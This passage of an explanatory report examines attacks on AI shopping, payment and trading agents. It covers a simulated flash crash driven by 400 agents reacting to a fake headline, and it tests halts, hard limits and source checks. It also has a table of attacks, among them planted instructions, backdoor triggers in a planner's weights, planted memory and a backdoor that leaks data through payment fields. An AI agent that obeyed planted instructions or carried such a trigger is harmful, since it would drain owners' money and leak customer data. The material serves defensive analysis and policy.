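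Dautner (2026) reported in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* that the x402 Foundation began formal operations in July, with Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe among its backers. PayPal joined the foundation's governing board on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*.

Mao and colleagues compared eight agent protocols and interfaces on five points: the integrity of the agent, authorization of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. None covered all five. In their comparison, protecting the model from manipulation is outside the scope of AP2 and x402. That is reasonable for a payment protocol, but the protection then has to come from elsewhere.

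### Fifteen trading designs without a brake

Wang and Saxena also looked for limits in their review of 15 academic trading designs. None of the 15 papers describes a halt that works without calling the model, and none combines a record of where news came from with confirmation from a second source. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field the model fills in on its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither.

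The seven releases are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. Somebody who connects one to a brokerage account could add the missing limits at the same time. But TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, so many people may start from it, and they might reasonably assume that its risk team limits losses, even though that team is itself made up of model calls.

### One headline and 400 agents

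To measure the harm from the missing controls, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, at staggered times. It buys or sells as often as Luna, DeepSeek's model or Gemini did in the researchers' tests with similar prices and news, and when it sells, it sells all its shares. When the price falls below $100, other traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar of the drop below $100. Fourteen out of 15 agents see the fake headline, which reports an accounting investigation.

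The price stops falling when the other traders buy as fast as the agents sell, which gives a rough estimate of the drop in dollars:

$$\text{drop}\approx\frac{\text{shares sold per second}}{80}$$

A seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6 percent. The 400 agents together hold the same number of shares, but those that see the headline sell within four minutes. They sell about 467 shares a second, which should lower the price by about $5.83. The simulated price fell further, by about 9.6 percent, probably because the agents' orders arrive in lumps and because each simulated sale moves the price more when trading is volatile. Every run with 400 agents produced a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5 percent.

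US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the simulation, no pause occurred in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales take four minutes and the average covers five, so the band moves down along with the price.

The researchers then gave the 400 agents controls outside the model. A halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally fast fall. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading after a 3 percent loss. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall in price when the agents behave like DeepSeek's model.

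| Controls | Fake headline | Large seller, no attack | Severe crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With hard limits alone, 6 percent of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold on the news before any had lost 3 percent. The source check worked perfectly against the headline only because the simulated headline had no second source. When the check failed for half the agents, 88 percent of runs crashed.

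The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what it does after it triggers. In the simulation, it stopped the agent from trading. When the researchers instead used an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the position, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales lowered the price enough to trigger more agents' stop-losses. A stop-loss can therefore protect one owner and still be dangerous when hundreds of agents have one on the same stock.

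The simulated crash depends on several assumptions. When the agents' decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 did so in 97 percent. The simulated stock is also thinly traded, and each agent holds $30,000 of it. Robinhood's agentic accounts average about $1,700, so roughly 7,000 of them, each invested entirely in this stock, would hold as much as the 400 agents.

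The halt also interrupts trading when there is no shock. Under those conditions, agents that behave like Google's Gemini moved the market enough to trigger it 2.4 times an hour on average. Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, that would be nearly 16 halts, or more than two and a half hours without new orders. A looser threshold reduced the rate to 1.5 an hour. DeepSeek's agents triggered the halt 0.6 times an hour at the stricter threshold.

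The controls in the main test also applied to every agent. An owner who installs a halt on their own agent avoids selling near the bottom but can't stop the other 399 from selling. A broker could stop them, since it sees all of its customers' orders and can apply one rule to them.

### Harm within the limits

Under a cap of $200 a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for three days can take $600 from one agent. If the same text works on 10,000 agents, the thief can take

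$$200\times 3\times 10{,}000=6{,}000{,}000\text{ dollars}$$

while every agent stays within its cap. This is the worst case, since the text would have to reach all 10,000 agents and each would have to be free to pay the thief.

The company that runs the agents can lower this figure by limiting the total that its customers' agents send to any new payee. If it holds further payments once that total reaches $50,000, the thief would need 120 accounts to collect the $6 million. Criminals do open many accounts, and Mao and colleagues warn of agents that split payments to stay under reporting thresholds. But opening 120 accounts takes more work than opening one, and it gives investigators more to trace.

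A $3 charge for a fake software license, like the one Zscaler found online, is small enough to pass almost any spending cap. A list of allowed payees would stop it, unless the agent needs to buy from sellers its owner has never heard of.

A cap also limits what the agent spends without checking what the owner gets. If a shopper allows up to $50 for a kettle and the agent pays $48 for one that costs $20 elsewhere, the shopper loses $28 even though the agent stayed within the budget. Qian and Kang's defense against altered photos checks the price before the click, which catches an item over the limit but not a poor choice under it. The software could compare prices across stores, but it would need another way to judge whether two kettles are equally good.

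For a trading agent, a position limit permits repeated bad trades. An attacker who gets an agent to buy high and sell low, losing 2 percent each time, would take about a third of the money after 20 rounds:

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

The agent never holds more than its position limit allows during the attack. A daily loss limit of 3 percent would stop the attack after the second round, which is a good reason to have both limits.

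Human approval can catch some of these cases because a person may recognize a bad deal. But someone who must approve 50 trades a day will probably stop reading them, and an owner who sees the same false headline as the agent may approve the sale too. Robinhood's customers can also turn approval off.

### What the limits do against each attack

| Attack | What limits can contain | What still gets through |
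|---|---|---|
| Altered photo or optimized text | Purchases over budget or from unapproved stores | A worse or more expensive product within the budget |
| Planted instruction | Transfers to strangers, and actions outside a fixed plan | Small purchases from permitted sellers, and false values in a permitted payment |
| False information | The size of each owner's loss, and mass selling if a halt covers enough agents | A bad trade within the limits |
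| Trigger in the weights | Forbidden payments, whatever the trigger is | Permitted actions on the attacker's signal |
| Planted memory | Payments to account numbers that the owner never entered | A lasting preference for one product, stock or source |
| Extraction and inversion | Almost nothing, unless the limits cover data as well as money | Prompts, customer records and trading strategies |

CaMeL's protection is weaker against a trigger in the weights than against a planted instruction, because it relies on the planner. If an attacker has trained the planner to react to the word "sneakers", a request from the owner that contains the word activates the trigger, and the harmful step becomes part of the trusted plan. A similar problem arises if the planner reads the agent's stored notes as trusted text. The payee list and the cap still apply in both cases, since they don't depend on the planner.

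Spending caps don't stop leaks, because a message containing a customer's bank details costs nothing to send. The software also has to restrict which records each tool can receive, as Gao and colleagues recommend. CaMeL's policies can do this because they track where each value came from and who may see it. The restriction has to cover payments too, since they can carry data in a reference field, as Liu and Yan's compressed-model backdoor showed.

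Ordinary programming errors can expose data despite such a policy. In FinRobot, one of the designs Wang and Saxena audited, a failed download sends the model an error message containing the owner's secret access token. A data rule also can't hide a strategy from someone who watches the agent's trades on a public blockchain.

### Regulators in 2026

Some of the missing controls are already required in conventional trading. Wang and Saxena cite a US rule, 15c3-5, under which brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU standards that require algorithmic traders to have pre-trade checks and a way to cancel all outstanding orders. A Robinhood customer's agent therefore trades through a broker that has its own limits. But a credit limit mainly prevents people from trading with money they don't have, so it wouldn't stop an agent from selling its owner's shares because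 of a hoax.

In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about agents that make similar trades. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures. For payments, Mao and colleagues interpret international anti-money-laundering guidance as requiring the company that operates the agents' platform to check customers, because no country licenses an agent as a financial institution.

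### The records that would show whether limits work

Brokers and payment companies could test these limits with data they already hold or could easily collect. For each confirmed attack, they would record which limits were in force, whether anyone had switched them off, how much the agent tried to spend, how much the software blocked, and how long the attack lasted. The most useful figure would be the share of stolen money that left through actions the limits allowed. If that share is small, lower caps and stricter payee lists are worth the inconvenience, but if most of the money leaves that way, companies should put more effort into detecting bad purchases and trades that look normal.

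A count of blocked payments could mislead, because a thief who knows the cap will ask for less. Companies should compare the sizes of disputed and ordinary payments. If disputed payments cluster just below the caps and approval thresholds, thieves have adapted to the limits.

To compare caps fairly, a company would randomly assign different default caps to customers who consent. But thefts may be too rare for this to work. If one account in 10,000 suffered a theft each year, Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts would produce about 15 cases, too few to tell a good cap from a slightly better one. Several companies would have to pool their records or stage harmless attacks on consenting customers, such as planting a request to pay an account the company controls and refunding any payment. The trial should also count how many legitimate payments each cap blocks and how many customers then turn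 it off.

For trading, regulators would need the times and sizes of agents' orders from several brokers, along with the model each agent uses. They could measure how often agents with the same model sell the same stock within a few minutes of each other, how far the price falls, and whether accounts with a halt sell less during those minutes than similar accounts without one.
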